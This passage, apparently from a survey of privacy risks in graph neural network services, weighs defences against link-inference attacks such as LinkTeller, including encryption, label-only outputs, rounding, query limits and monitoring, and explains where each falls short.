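Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who watches but does not tamper. Someone who controls the device could alter one node's values as they enter the enclave and check whether another node's label changes. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. Their experiments were transductive, so they did not test new nodes. In principle the design could handle new nodes, but the operator would have to deliver every new link to the enclave securely.

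### Encrypted inference

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Wu and colleagues note in the LinkTeller paper that Zhou and colleagues had already proposed using it for GNNs when one party holds the features and another holds the links. In principle, Bob could encrypt his features, Alice could run the model on them, and Bob could decrypt the result. Alice would learn nothing about the features, and Bob would learn nothing about the links from watching the computation.

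But Bob still gets the answer, and encryption is supposed to leave it unchanged. If he raises a's feature, b's decrypted output rises as it would without encryption, so LinkTeller would still work. Encryption wouldn't stop him in the transductive setting either, because he could decrypt two nodes' posteriors and compare them.

Encryption could even help an attacker. Alice can't read the encrypted features, so she can't notice that Bob keeps submitting the same nodes with small changes, and she would have to rely on counting his queries. Encryption also takes a lot of extra computation. It makes sense when the features need protection from the server, but an operator who wants to protect the links from callers also has to limit or alter the answers.

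### Returning less information

An operator can return only the predicted class in either setting without retraining the model, although callers lose the probabilities they might use to rank cases. This offered little protection in the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, where the caller supplies the graph. The AUC of their posterior-only attacks fell by at most 5.8 points on DBLP and Pubmed and barely changed on the other four graphs. Predicted classes still help reveal links because linked nodes often share a label.

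The probabilities added little because the model usually gave almost all the probability to one class. The researchers also tried "softening" the probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores by 20 before converting them. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 0 normally become about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002, but after softening they become 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Softening made the attacks more successful on most graphs. An attacker who receives the original probabilities with enough decimal places can soften them too, so a model's apparent confidence doesn't protect the graph.

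Rounding prevents that conversion by removing the smallest probabilities. But it can't protect better than returning labels alone, because an attacker can recover the label by taking the largest entry in the rounded posterior, unless rounding creates a tie. The same limit applies to *GRID*, which never changes the predicted class. In its tests on Cora, the AUC of one of the 2024 attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.61, but an attacker who ignored the altered probabilities and compared labels would probably have done much better.

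Returning only labels or rounding the posteriors should be more useful against LinkTeller, which relies on small changes in posteriors. But the LinkTeller paper points to attacks on image classifiers that need only the predicted labels, and an attacker could also make larger changes to the features. Suppose the service in the four-node example flags every node whose output is at least 0.4, and returns only the flags. It flags a, b and c. If the attacker changes a's feature from 1 to 0, a and b lose their flags and c keeps its flag, which reveals the link between a and b. A real node with many neighbours would be harder to flip, and the service could reject implausible features.

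### Limiting and monitoring queries

The LinkTeller paper suggests limiting how often callers can query each node. The operator would test different limits on validation data, choose one that weakens the attack without inconveniencing ordinary users, and investigate anyone who tries to exceed it. The paper does not test this defence.

Limiting the number of queries per node would make mapping a whole graph much harder, because LinkTeller includes every node in each of its hundreds of queries. But finding one person's links takes only two queries. The attacker queries 500 nodes, including the victim's, then changes the victim's features and queries the same nodes again to measure the victim's influence on the other 499. A limit of two queries per node would still allow this.

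The similarity attacks of He and colleagues and the 2024 attacks need even fewer queries, only one per node. Song and colleagues' attack queries only nodes that the attacker created, never the victim or the candidate. To interfere with it, the operator would have to limit how often users can check their own predictions. Applying one limit to all callers combined would also let an attacker use up a node's allowance and block legitimate users.

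Monitoring for suspicious patterns may work better than a fixed query limit, since LinkTeller's long run of nearly identical queries is easy to spot. An attacker could respond by spreading the queries over several accounts or by also changing irrelevant features, though this would make the measurement noisier. However, looking up two nodes and comparing their posteriors takes only two queries, which look exactly like normal use.
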